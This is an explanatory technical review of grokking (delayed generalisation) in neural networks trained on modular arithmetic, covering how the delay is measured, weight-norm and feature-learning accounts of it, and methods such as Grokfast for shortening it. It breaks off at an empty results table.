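# Speeding up and forecasting delayed generalisation (grokking) in neural network training

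## What is delayed generalisation, and how is the delay measured?

Delayed generalisation, or grokking, occurs when a neural network learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly early on, but does little better than guessing on other examples until much later in training. It then begins to get those right too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Researchers have studied it mostly in small networks on small mathematical tasks, where they can list every possible question and repeat an experiment in minutes.

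Addition modulo 97 is a typical task. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and has to return the remainder after dividing their sum by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs. An experimenter picks a random 30% of them, about 2,823, for training (this share is the data fraction). The other 6,586 are the held-out data, which most papers call test or validation data. Each number enters the network as a symbol, with nothing to show that 14 comes after 13. Random guessing is correct about 1% of the time.

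Two curves then describe the run, one for accuracy on the training pairs and one for accuracy on the held-out pairs. In the preprint *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on this task with 40% of the pairs. Over three runs, training accuracy reached 99% after roughly 200 steps and held-out accuracy after roughly 3,000. At step 1,000, the network would have appeared only to have memorised the training pairs.

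Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on a dozen such tables, including modular addition. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, trained on half of the data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level and improved very little before step 100,000. This case is deliberately extreme. To emphasise how late generalisation can come, they switched off weight decay, which otherwise helped generalisation more than anything else they tried.

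No strict definition has emerged since. The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that researchers tend to consider a run more "grokking-like" when the gap is long, the training accuracy is near perfect and the jump is abrupt. It adds that the jump looks abrupt partly because researchers measure accuracy, since plots of the loss look less remarkable.

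### What happens in a training step

The loss is a single figure for how badly the network does on its training examples. It falls as the network puts more probability on the correct answers. Gradient descent works out, for every weight (every adjustable number in the network), how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With weight decay, one step is

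θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

where θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient, η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move, and λ for the strength of the weight decay. The first term shrinks every weight slightly, whatever the data. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, common values in this literature, each step takes 0.1% off every weight, and a weight with no gradient to hold it up would halve in about 690 steps.

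Most of the experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps the shrinking term but replaces g with a running average of recent gradients divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. When Truong and colleagues used plain gradient descent instead, at the settings of the example above, the network did not memorise the training data within 20,000 steps. Training accuracy peaked at 1.9%, apparently because the shrinking overwhelmed the gradient. They tried only that one configuration.

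The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay reduces it, while the gradient may increase it. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it usually fixes both the initial weights and which pairs go into the training set. Two runs that differ only in their seed can generalise at quite different times, so a result from one seed is weak evidence.

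### Two ways to fit the same data

A network can fit 2,823 sums by storing each one, which doesn't help with the other 6,586, or by finding a method that works for all of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified such a method in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the pairs and generalised after around 10,000 steps, with similar curves for all five seeds.

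What they found inside is a circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, and it does addition by rotation. It first places each number on a circle, turning a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the frequency. Next it combines the two inputs through the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

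and its counterpart for the sine. Two numbers have now become one angle, and a sum that runs past p simply comes round the circle again, as modular addition requires. Finally the circuit gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. For example, with modulus 97 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer. The main model of Nanda and colleagues used five. Deleting those five reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly, which is good evidence that the network uses this circuit to compute its answers. They also found that the circuit forms before held-out accuracy starts to improve. The number of frequencies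 varies between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), transformers on this kind of task use between three and eight, while simpler networks without attention use as many as half the modulus, which would be 48 for addition modulo 97.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses weight norm to explain why training moves from the first solution to the second when the first already fits the data. Even at perfect training accuracy, larger weights still reduce the loss a little by making the network more confident, which means raising the score of the correct answer further above the rest. Weight decay, however, penalises large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from a small norm, and when the two pressures balance, the more efficient circuit ends up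 stronger. A memorising circuit needs extra norm for nearly every additional example, whereas the rotation circuit handles new examples without extra norm, so with enough training data the general circuit is more efficient. If it is also slower to learn, generalisation is delayed because the network memorises first and norm then shifts gradually to the general circuit. In a toy simulation with both circuits hard-coded, Varma and colleagues got delayed generalisation when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. The delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed, and the general circuit never took over when it was less efficient.

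Weight decay cannot fully explain delayed generalisation, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues generalised without it. Nanda and colleagues, however, report that their networks did not generalise late without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay). The tasks and data fractions differ, which may explain the disagreement. Training length may also contribute, because the standard runs of Nanda and colleagues ended at 40,000 steps, well before the division run began to generalise.

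### Starting and stopping the clock

Truong and colleagues use the simplest convention. They define the memorisation time as the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and the generalisation time as the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 99%. The delay is the generalisation time minus the memorisation time, which in their example is about 3,000 − 200 = 2,800 steps. The period between the two times is the plateau.

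Other papers use different thresholds. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a preprint on modular division, measure the delay from 99% training accuracy to 98% held-out accuracy. They chose the lower held-out threshold because some runs stayed above 98% for many epochs before matching training accuracy, and they did not want to count that as grokking. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a single-author preprint from the same group as the addition example, describes a representative study as using a 90% threshold. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of training in which held-out accuracy reaches a certain level almost at once. Any higher target takes far longer to reach or, with few parameters and strong regularisation, is never reached. The same run can therefore count as prompt, delayed or failed generalisation,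 depending on the threshold.

The choice of accuracy threshold also affects the measured speed-up, which is the generalisation time of the ordinary run divided by that of the changed run. Suppose the ordinary run passes 90% test accuracy at step 3,000 and 99% at step 3,400, and an intervention moves these to steps 1,000 and 2,800. The speed-up is 3 at the lower threshold and about 1.2 at the higher one, and both figures are correct. Dividing delays instead of generalisation times can make an intervention that only slows memorisation look like a speed-up. If memorisation moves from step 200 to step 2,000 and generalisation stays at step 3,000, the delay falls from 2,800 steps to 1,000, but the network generalises no sooner.

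The measured start of the delay also depends on how training accuracy is scored. Song and Ye train with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, and they score training accuracy while dropout is active. In a check using random labels, which a network can only memorise, they instead scored accuracy after each epoch with dropout off, and the same networks appeared to memorise two to fourteen times faster.

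The delay can be counted in steps or in epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Nanda and colleagues use the whole training set at every step, so one epoch is one step. Song and Ye use batches of 512, so one epoch takes ten steps for division modulo 97 with half the data (4,656 examples). Neither unit measures computing time. A method that halves the number of steps but doubles the computation in each saves no computing time, and only a wall-clock comparison on the same hardware would show this.

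### Runs that end too early

A run that has not generalised when its training budget runs out cannot be distinguished from one that never would. Truong and colleagues saw no generalisation within 50,000 steps when weight decay was 0.01 instead of 1. But by their own formula, in which the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, such a run should need something like 280,000 steps. Most of Power and colleagues' experiments stopped at 100,000 steps, a budget that would have missed their own discovery, because the division run only began to improve at about that point. Their negative results are therefore uncertain too. One operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised within the budget, even with 95% of the data used for training. It may be impossible for a small transformer to learn, or it may just need perhaps ten times as many steps.

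The measured delay also depends on how authors treat unfinished runs when averaging. Song and Ye leave them out of their mean times, and in one fit of memorisation times that meant dropping 1,076 runs and keeping 3,324. They disclose this, but it makes slow settings look faster than they are, because only the quick runs count. It can even make a helpful intervention look harmful. If the intervention lets the slowest seeds finish just inside the budget, the average generalisation time may go up. Any average should therefore be reported with the number of finished runs. Where the baseline run never finished, the speed-up can only be a lower bound. For example, a run that generalises at step 5,000 is at least ten times faster than a baseline that still hadn't generalised at step 50,000.

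More training does not always turn a low score into a high one. Varma and colleagues produced networks that improved late but levelled off at 83% held-out accuracy, by choosing an amount of training data at which the two circuits were about equally efficient. Such a network never passes a 99% threshold, though it has clearly done more than memorise. Truong's audit procedure separates such runs from the others before comparing any times, and separately flags runs that stopped too soon to judge.

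### Shortening, predicting, forecasting

Research on the delay has three aims, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. The first aim is to shorten the delay. To test whether a change does this, researchers compare runs with and without it, using the same seeds and the same threshold. A method can pass this test even if no theory explains why it works.

Another aim is to predict whether a run will generalise at all. According to Truong and colleagues, earlier work by Notsawo and others did this using oscillations early in training, but did not predict how long the delay would be. A fair test must include runs that never generalise, because a predictor that always predicts generalisation would be perfectly accurate on a set of runs that all succeed. The limited training budget is a bigger problem here, since some runs counted as failures might have generalised with more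 training.

Forecasting when a network will generalise is harder still. The measures of success are the error in steps and the lead time, the number of steps between the forecast and generalisation. Truong and colleagues attempt this with a formula that takes the weight norm at memorisation as an input. In the addition example, the formula therefore cannot give a forecast before about step 200, which would still leave a lead time of about 2,800 steps.

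## What determines how long the delay lasts?

Truong and colleagues base their forecasting formula on a simple account of the plateau outlined in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). A network needs larger weights to memorise its training data than to generalise. After memorisation the gradient is close to zero, so weight decay causes most of the remaining change in the weights. On this account, the delay is the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights enough for the network to generalise.

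### How fast the weights shrink

If the gradient is zero, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. It therefore multiplies the squared weight norm V by (1 − ηλ)², which is very nearly 1 − 2ηλ. After t steps

V ≈ V_mem · e^(−2ηλt)

where V_mem is the value at memorisation. Suppose that held-out accuracy jumps once V has fallen to some threshold V*. Solving for t gives

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2ηλ)

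For example, take η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and suppose V has to fall to a quarter of its starting value. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing by 2ηλ = 0.002 gives about 693 steps. Halving either λ or η doubles this to 1,386 steps. The starting norm matters less because it enters through a logarithm, so V would have to start four times higher to double the delay.

The derivation only works if the network memorises the training data, the gradient stays small compared with the weight decay throughout the plateau, and a threshold V* exists. Truong and colleagues prove the rate of shrinking but have to measure V*.

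Shrinking the weights can't explain generalisation by itself, either. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the scores for all the candidate answers shrink together, so the highest-scoring answer usually stays the same and accuracy doesn't change. The weight vector also has to change direction. In the addition example, it turned by about 48° between memorisation and generalisation. When Truong and colleagues froze the norm or switched off weight decay at memorisation, it turned by only about 12°. None of those six networks generalised, whereas all three ordinary ones did.

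AdamW breaks the small-gradient assumption, because its steps can stay at their ordinary size even when the gradient is tiny. These steps add norm while weight decay removes it. Across 39 runs of a one-layer transformer, V shrank at about 0.24 times the rate 2ηλ, which would lengthen the 693 steps above to about 2,900. The factor was 0.21 for a network without attention, and 0.18 and 0.37 for two versions of a two-layer transformer. Truong and colleagues can't derive the factor from AdamW's settings, so forecasting with the formula requires measuring it first.

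*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version by the same group and also a preprint, gives the rate as ηλ. The correct rate is 2ηλ, because V is a square and so shrinks twice as fast as the weights. The group measured a rate of 0.0014 per step where ηλ was 0.001, and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by about 40%. Compared with the correct value of 0.002, AdamW slows the shrinking by 30%. The factor of 0.24 in the later version implies an even lower rate of about 0.0005. At least part of that difference probably comes from the fitting method, since the earlier fit let V level off above zero and the later one did not.

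### The formula against measured delays

The earlier preprint reports the larger set of tests, with 293 runs, mostly of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. With ten seeds at each setting, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raised the mean generalisation time about sixfold, from 2,100 to 12,700 steps, whereas the formula suggests a roughly tenfold rise. Truong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to changes in the norms. A simpler reason is that generalisation time includes memorisation, which took about half of the 2,100 steps. Their norm-adjusted figures imply that the delay itself rose from roughly 1,000 to 12,000 steps, so it was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay. Nanda and colleagues, a separate group, also found that networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay.

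The relation holds only for intermediate values of the weight decay λ. With λ at 0.01 or below, no network generalised within 15,000 steps, though the runs may simply have been too short. At λ = 2 only three of ten networks generalised, all late, and at λ = 5 none did. Weight decay that strong seems to stop the network from building up the large weights that memorisation needs.

The learning rate fits the predicted inverse relation less well. Lowering η twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, should lengthen training about twentyfold, but the mean generalisation time rose about 120-fold, from 840 to about 100,000 steps, and one of the five seeds at the lowest rate never finished. This conflicts with the group's later preprint, which reports a regression over the same range of learning rates that comes out close to the prediction.

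The delay also depends less on the norm ratio than the correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays suggests. That correlation comes from 49 runs with moduli from 53 to 127. Over this range the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps, while the formula predicted a fall from 1,679 to only 1,004, so it gets the order right but understates the change. The delay for multiplication modulo 97 was about 3.5 times as long as for addition. The preprint attributes this to the larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about a fifth larger, so something other than how much the norm has to change must account for most of the difference.

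### A case with a proof

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), a peer-reviewed ICML paper, proves the whole sequence of events for a much simpler model, ridge regression. This model predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features and keeps the weights θ small by adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the squared error. It has m features and is trained on n examples, with m larger than n. The correct answers come from a weighted sum of the same features, with unknown weights θ*. Training uses plain gradient descent from random initial weights with variance ν².

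The delay arises because n training examples can constrain at most n of the m directions in weight space. Changing the weights along the remaining directions, of which there are at least m − n, does not affect the training answers. The data contribute no gradient in these directions, so each step only multiplies the weights' components there by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The random initial values of these components still cause errors on new examples, so the model fits its training data quickly but generalises only after they have decayed.

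Xu and colleagues prove that the training error falls below a small value ε early on, that the error on new data stays above a chosen level c long afterwards, and that it too eventually falls below ε. If t₁ is the last step at which the training error is still at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the error on new data is down to c, then with high probability

t₁ ≤ n · ln(6b²‖θ₀‖² / ε) / (2ηs)

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ)

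Here θ₀ is the initial weights and b is the maximum length of a feature vector. The number s measures how strongly the training data constrain the direction they constrain least, leaving out directions they don't constrain at all. The smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, σ, measures their spread in the direction where they vary least. The theorem requires enough examples and features and a small enough λ. Weight decay appears only in the bound on t₂, so reducing λ can make the gap arbitrarily long.

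For normally distributed features and weights θ* of length 1, with c = ε, they derive the sharper bound

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (8mε) ] / (2.02ηλ)

in which the rate 2ηλ from the simple derivation reappears, apart from a 1% allowance. With the default values in their experiments (m = 1,000, n = 100, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, ε = 0.01), it puts t₂ at no less than about 12,000 steps. The matching bound on t₁ works out at about 1,500, taking the value of s that theory gives for large samples.

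The same formulas show how to remove the delay. Raising λ tenfold lowers the bound on t₂ to about 1,200 steps, which is less than the bound on t₁, so the theorem no longer guarantees any delay. Smaller initial weights also help. The logarithm is negative once ν² is below about 0.09, and a model that starts from zero has no initial weights to decay. More training examples shorten the delay by slowing the fit to the training data, while the number of features hardly matters. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the measured times followed the predicted dependence on 1/λ and ln ν². However, raising λ too far pulls the weights away from the correct answer.

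It is uncertain how far this result carries over to modular arithmetic, because the proof assumes fixed features and noiseless labels. Xu and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in a two-layer network, but its task was to output zero for every input. The proof does show that a long delay can occur without a deep network or AdamW. It also shows that the total weight norm is a crude measure, because the delay depends on the part of the weights that the training data don't determine.

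### Waiting for new features

A network that learns modular addition has to learn features such as the circles in the rotation circuit. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to the time before this feature learning starts. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, set by its random initial weights. In the rich regime, the features change. A network may first fit its training data with the initial features, which generalise badly, and find useful ones only when the training loss is already low.

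"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" gives three conditions for a delay. The network must start in the lazy regime. Its initial features must be poorly suited to the task, or it would generalise straight away. There must also be enough data for generalisation to be possible, but not so much that fitting the training set already makes the network perform well on unseen data. One way to make a network lazier is to multiply its output by a large constant, since tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data.

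None of these conditions involves weight decay, so the account could also cover runs without it, like the million-step division run of Power and colleagues. However, it has no formula as simple as the one for shrinking weights. According to Xu and colleagues, nobody has yet proved the full sequence of overfitting, delay and generalisation for a move from lazy to rich training. Their own model has fixed features, so it never leaves the lazy regime, yet it still generalises late. A change of features can therefore cause a delay but is not necessary for one. Feature change and slowly shrinking weights can also occur together, since large initial weights tend to make a network lazy and also leave more for weight decay to remove.

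### Why larger networks can show a delay when smaller ones don't

A delay also occurs only if the network memorises before it generalises, and whether it does so depends on its size. Song and Ye estimated the speeds of memorisation and generalisation for transformers of different sizes learning modular division. They timed generalisation on the real task, and memorisation by training the same network on an equivalent amount of data with random labels.

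Memorisation time depended mainly on how full the network was. They estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. If f is the number of bits in the training labels divided by this capacity, and P is the number of parameters, their fitted laws for modulus p are

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f) epochs

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11) epochs

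For division modulo 97 with half the data, the labels contain about 31,000 bits. By these laws, a network with 100,000 parameters would need about 1,300 epochs to memorise them but only about 290 to generalise, so it should show no delay, even though it has room to store the labels two and a half times over. With a million parameters, memorisation takes about 5 epochs and generalisation about 22. A delay appears because the extra parameters speed up memorisation far more than generalisation.

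The tests covered ten moduli between 97 and 139, with ten seeds for each network size. Ranking the moduli by the size at which the two measured times cross gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which delays began (a rank correlation of 0.988). However, consistent delays began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point. Song and Ye count a size only if all ten seeds show a delay, which should raise the observed starting point, so a loose criterion doesn't explain the gap. The gap may arise because random labels take longer to memorise than a real division table.

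They also used the fitted laws to predict what happens at larger moduli. Very large networks memorise in about three epochs and can't get much faster, while their generalisation time keeps falling, so the curves cross a second time and delays occur only between the two crossings. This range narrows as the modulus grows, and they estimated that it disappears at about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). They still found consistent delays at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the delays did disappear, but at a larger modulus than estimated. The comparison also held when they varied weight decay, learning rate, data fraction or task, but the offset changed each time, so the crossing gives a usable size only after calibration. They had too few usable comparisons to tell whether it holds for initial weight scale and network depth.

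### Holding the norm in place

A high norm could cause the delay or merely accompany it. In another preprint from the same group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this by directly controlling the norm of a small network without attention, trained with AdamW on addition modulo 59.

Without intervention, these networks passed 90% held-out accuracy at nearly the same norm every time. The norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the data fraction went from 30% to 65%. In a set of runs with λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the generalisation time sevenfold but the norm at generalisation by less than 1%. This norm looks like a threshold that the network has to reach before it generalises.

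The norm clamp tests whether the weight norm affects how long the delay lasts. From a fixed step after memorisation, it rescales all the weights after every update to keep the norm at ρ times its usual value at generalisation. Runs with the same seed use the same training data and are identical until the clamp begins. Truong and colleagues ran 16 seeds at each setting for up to 30,000 steps in the main experiment, and later repeated the clamp on a one-layer attention model. The median generalisation times at η = 0.001 were as follows.

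| Held norm ρ | Network without attention (steps) | Attention model without LayerNorm (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

Networks generalised at every norm in the table, including norms well above the supposed threshold, so no particular norm is required. How long they took depended steeply on the norm, roughly as

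generalisation time ∝ e^(aρ)

with a about 7.5 for the network without attention. The same value fitted four moduli from 41 to 71, with 12 seeds at each setting. At modulus 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 did not generalise within the budget, perhaps because the norm was too small for the solution to form.

The preprint's headline figure is that the norm changes generalisation time about 19-fold, from 1,492 to 27,925 as ρ rises from 0.85 to 1.30. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the times in the table differ only ninefold, close to the 9.5-fold difference that a = 7.5 predicts. Extending the exponential to 1.30 overestimates the time because growth slows at high norms. In longer runs at ρ = 1.30, generalisation took 71% of the extrapolated time for modulus 59 and 39% for modulus 41.

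Several controls support a causal reading. Clamping at ρ = 1.00 caused no delay, even though it involves the same rescaling at every step. Rescaling the weights once and then training without a clamp had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. A sustained clamp changed the time 7.3-fold between ρ = 0.90 and 1.15, whereas a single rescaling changed it only 1.2-fold over a wider range.

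The comparison with ordinary weight decay is less convincing. Holding the norm low sped up generalisation no more than stronger weight decay did, so Truong and colleagues claim no separate effect for low norms. They do claim one for high norms, arguing that no weight-decay setting reaches norms of 63 to 71. But they compared only settings from λ = 1 to λ = 8, all at or above the usual strength, and the same preprint reports that networks trained with λ = 0.3 generalise at a norm of about 63 (ρ = 1.15). They didn't compare the clamp with weaker weight decay, which could have shown whether the clamp causes more delay than a high norm reached in the ordinary way.

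The clamp results also conflict with the frozen runs in the group's May preprint, none of which generalised. Truong and colleagues now think such runs would have generalised if trained for longer. They have good reason to, because networks held at ρ = 1.30 with η = 0.001 typically needed about 28,000 steps to generalise. In an earlier report, they had stopped at 20,000 steps and concluded that generalisation was prevented. But in the May experiments the squared norm after generalisation was about 4% of its value at memorisation. A network frozen at memorisation therefore has about five times the norm of one that has generalised, which is far outside the range tested with the clamp. It is unknown whether such a network would ever generalise, and the clamp preprint leaves open whether there is a norm above which generalisation never happens.

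LayerNorm, a component of most transformers, changes the result. It rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant hardly affects the output. In an attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalisation was no longer constant. Only the last layer of weights, which comes after the final rescaling, kept a nearly constant norm. Clamping any single group of weights changed the generalisation time by at most a factor of two. When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the exponential relation returned with *a* ≈ 15, twice as steep as before.

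### The case against the norm

Several studies have found late generalisation without the falling norm that the norm account predicts. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction with Adam and no weight decay. The norm rose throughout and the networks still generalised late, so a falling norm is not a general requirement. The theorem that Truong and colleagues claim proves such a requirement assumes weight decay, so it doesn't cover these runs. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha (2024) also saw late generalisation with a rising norm, on handwritten digits and film reviews.

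*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) tested whether a smaller norm is enough to explain faster generalisation. The researchers took a network that had already generalised, kept only its important connections and reset these to their initial values. The resulting sparse network generalised much sooner than full networks scaled to the same initial norm, so the arrangement of the connections matters apart from the initial norm. The experiment is weaker evidence about the norm during training, because it matched only the initial norms, and the clamp controls suggest that training soon erases a difference in the initial norm.

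The norm may not be the right thing to penalise. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) examines training that favours other properties, such as having few non-zero weights. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, this can also produce late generalisation, often while the Euclidean norm grows. If so, weight decay is one of several pressures that can move a network off its memorised solution, and the norm tracks progress only when weight decay is the pressure responsible.

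The 2026 preprint *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* provides a sharper test. It adds a term to the loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of examples that belong together in the task. This raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Based on the clamp results, that should have slowed generalisation enormously, but one run generalised after 2,000 epochs, 2.75 times sooner than the ordinary run with the same seed. Other runs stalled. For each run with the added term, the experimenters then repeated ordinary training with the same seed and data, forcing the norm to match that run's at every epoch. None of these 15 runs generalised.

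A high norm therefore did great harm in ordinary training and much less when the loss had the extra term, probably because of its effect on the scores. In the 15 failed runs the scores grew to around 10,000, at which point the network is practically certain of its training answers and the loss has almost no gradient. The extra term kept its confidence at about 0.6 to 0.7. Moderate confidence alone wasn't enough, since a version of the term that grouped the examples at random had the same effect on confidence but never led to generalisation. Still, the effect on the scores would explain why the norm matters when it controls their size and why it loses most of its influence under LayerNorm.

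By Truong and colleagues' account, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the transition to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. A higher norm makes the same update relatively smaller, so a clamp changes both the norm and the effective learning rate. Going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.30 makes the weights about 1.5 times larger and lowers the effective learning rate by roughly that factor, yet generalisation took 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate itself eightfold shortened training by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.3, depending on the norm. In these networks, then, the effective learning rate can explain only a small part of the clamp's effect. With LayerNorm, the weight norm has much less influence on the output, and the effective learning rate may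 well be the more important of the two.

Truong and colleagues reply that their critics work mostly in settings where the norm doesn't determine the scale of the output. Their own experiments support this for LayerNorm, but it doesn't explain why Singh and colleagues, who also used modular arithmetic, saw the norm rise. The clamping results do show that, in small networks without LayerNorm, holding the norm high during otherwise ordinary training on modular addition makes generalisation happen much later. However, these results come from one group and haven't been peer reviewed, and they don't show that the norm must fall or that the same norm will produce the same delay under a different loss.

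## How much does changing the gradients or the optimiser shorten the delay?

The norm clamp rescales the weights after each step. Other methods change the step by altering the gradient, the loss or the optimiser's update rule. Their published speed-ups range from none to about 50-fold, and much of that variation comes from differences in the baselines rather than the methods.

### Amplifying slow gradients

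Each weight's gradients over the course of training form a signal with some components that change slowly and others that change quickly. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Grokfast* that the fast components produce memorisation and the slow ones generalisation. Their method, also called Grokfast, amplifies the slow components before the optimiser uses the gradient.

The simpler of its two versions stores the last w gradients, averages them and passes on

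g + K · (average of the last w gradients)

where K is the filter gain. A grid search favoured w = 100 and K = 5. Storing 100 gradients for every weight takes a lot of memory, so the other version keeps a single running average s, which it updates at each step:

s ← βs + (1 − β)g

It then passes g + Ks to the optimiser. The smoothing parameter β sets how far back the average reaches, roughly 50 steps at β = 0.98.

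At β = 0.98 and K = 2, this filter amplifies slow components of the gradient much more than fast ones. If the gradient is constant, the average s settles at the same value, so g + 2s is three times g. If the gradient flips sign at every step, the fastest possible oscillation, the average keeps only (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 0.02/1.98, or about 1%, of the gradient's size, so adding 2s increases the gradient by only about 2%. The filter multiplies a component that repeats every 1,000 steps by about 2.9 and one that repeats every 100 steps by about 1.3.

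Adam and AdamW divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so tripling the whole gradient would hardly change their steps. The filter can only work with these optimisers by changing the balance between the gradient's slow and fast components.

Like Grokfast, ordinary momentum uses a running average of gradients, but in place of the current gradient. The average inside Adam, with its usual smoothing of 0.9, leaves a constant gradient unchanged and shrinks one that flips sign every step to about 5% of its size. Grokfast leaves the fast components almost unchanged and amplifies the slow ones. It changes the gradient before the optimiser uses it, so it can be combined with an optimiser that has its own momentum. Lee and colleagues prove that for gradient descent with momentum, filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the updates. The proof doesn't cover Adam, whose division step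 isn't linear, so for Adam they rely on experiments.

### Fifty times faster than what?

The main experiment trained a two-layer transformer with about 423,000 weights on multiplication modulo 97, using Adam and batches of 512 examples. The table gives the time to reach 95% held-out accuracy.

| Training | Steps | Speed-up in steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39,890 | 1 | 5,984 |
| Moving average | 2,940 | 13.6 | – |
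| Moving average, from step 500 | 1,920 | 20.8 | – |
| Moving average and weight decay | 790 | 50.5 | 292 |
| Exponential average and weight decay | 910 | 43.8 | 137 |

Starting the filter at step 500, roughly when the network had memorised its training data, worked better than using it from the beginning. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 gave the well-known 50-fold reduction in training steps. The same run was 20.5 times faster in wall-clock time, because averaging 100 stored gradients made each step about 2.4 times slower. The exponential version barely slows each step, so it finished in less than half the time despite needing more steps.

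When Lee and colleagues passed on only the averaged gradient after step 500, without the raw gradient, the network did not converge. Using the average alone from the start made training much slower and less stable. Slow gradients are evidently not enough to produce generalisation on their own.

The 50-fold speedup comes from the filter and weight decay together, apparently compared with a baseline that had no weight decay. The filter alone accounts for a factor of 13.6, and weight decay for a further factor of 3.7. Lee and colleagues tried the same weight decay of 0.01 without the filter, and training became unstable. This shows that 0.01 was a poor setting for the baseline, but a smaller value might have worked. They do not say how many seeds the step figures are based on.

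Their other tests used data closer to ordinary machine learning: images, molecules and text. In all three, the experimenters kept the training set small and started the network from enlarged initial weights, which are known to produce a delay. On 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the time to generalise fell from 44,022 to 2,001 steps, a 22-fold speed-up, and final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The results table lists these step counts as times to 95% held-out accuracy, but neither run can have reached that level if the final accuracies are right.

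It is also doubtful that the filter caused most of this speed-up. With its settings (K = 0.1, β = 0.8), it boosted a constant gradient by only 10%, and AdamW would cancel most of that because it divides each update by the gradient's recent magnitude. The filtered run also had a weight decay of 2, whereas the baseline seems to have used PyTorch's AdamW default of 0.01. That 200-fold difference is a more likely explanation.

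For the other two tasks, Lee and colleagues report better final results. One network predicted a property of molecules from the QM9 collection, with only 100 molecules for training and validation together. The changed training lowered its minimum validation loss from 0.00659 to 0.00348. Another network judged whether IMDb film reviews were positive, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. These results suggest that the changed training can help outside arithmetic, but they don't measure the delay.

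### Grokfast against stronger baselines

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) retested Grokfast in *NeuralGrok* while developing their own method. They used a weight decay of 0.001 in every run, because they had found that ordinary training could hardly generalise at 0.01, and took Grokfast's other settings from the original work. They trained on half of the examples. The table shows the steps to 95% held-out accuracy, with a dash where the network did not generalise within a million steps.

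| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, moving average | Grokfast, exponential | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
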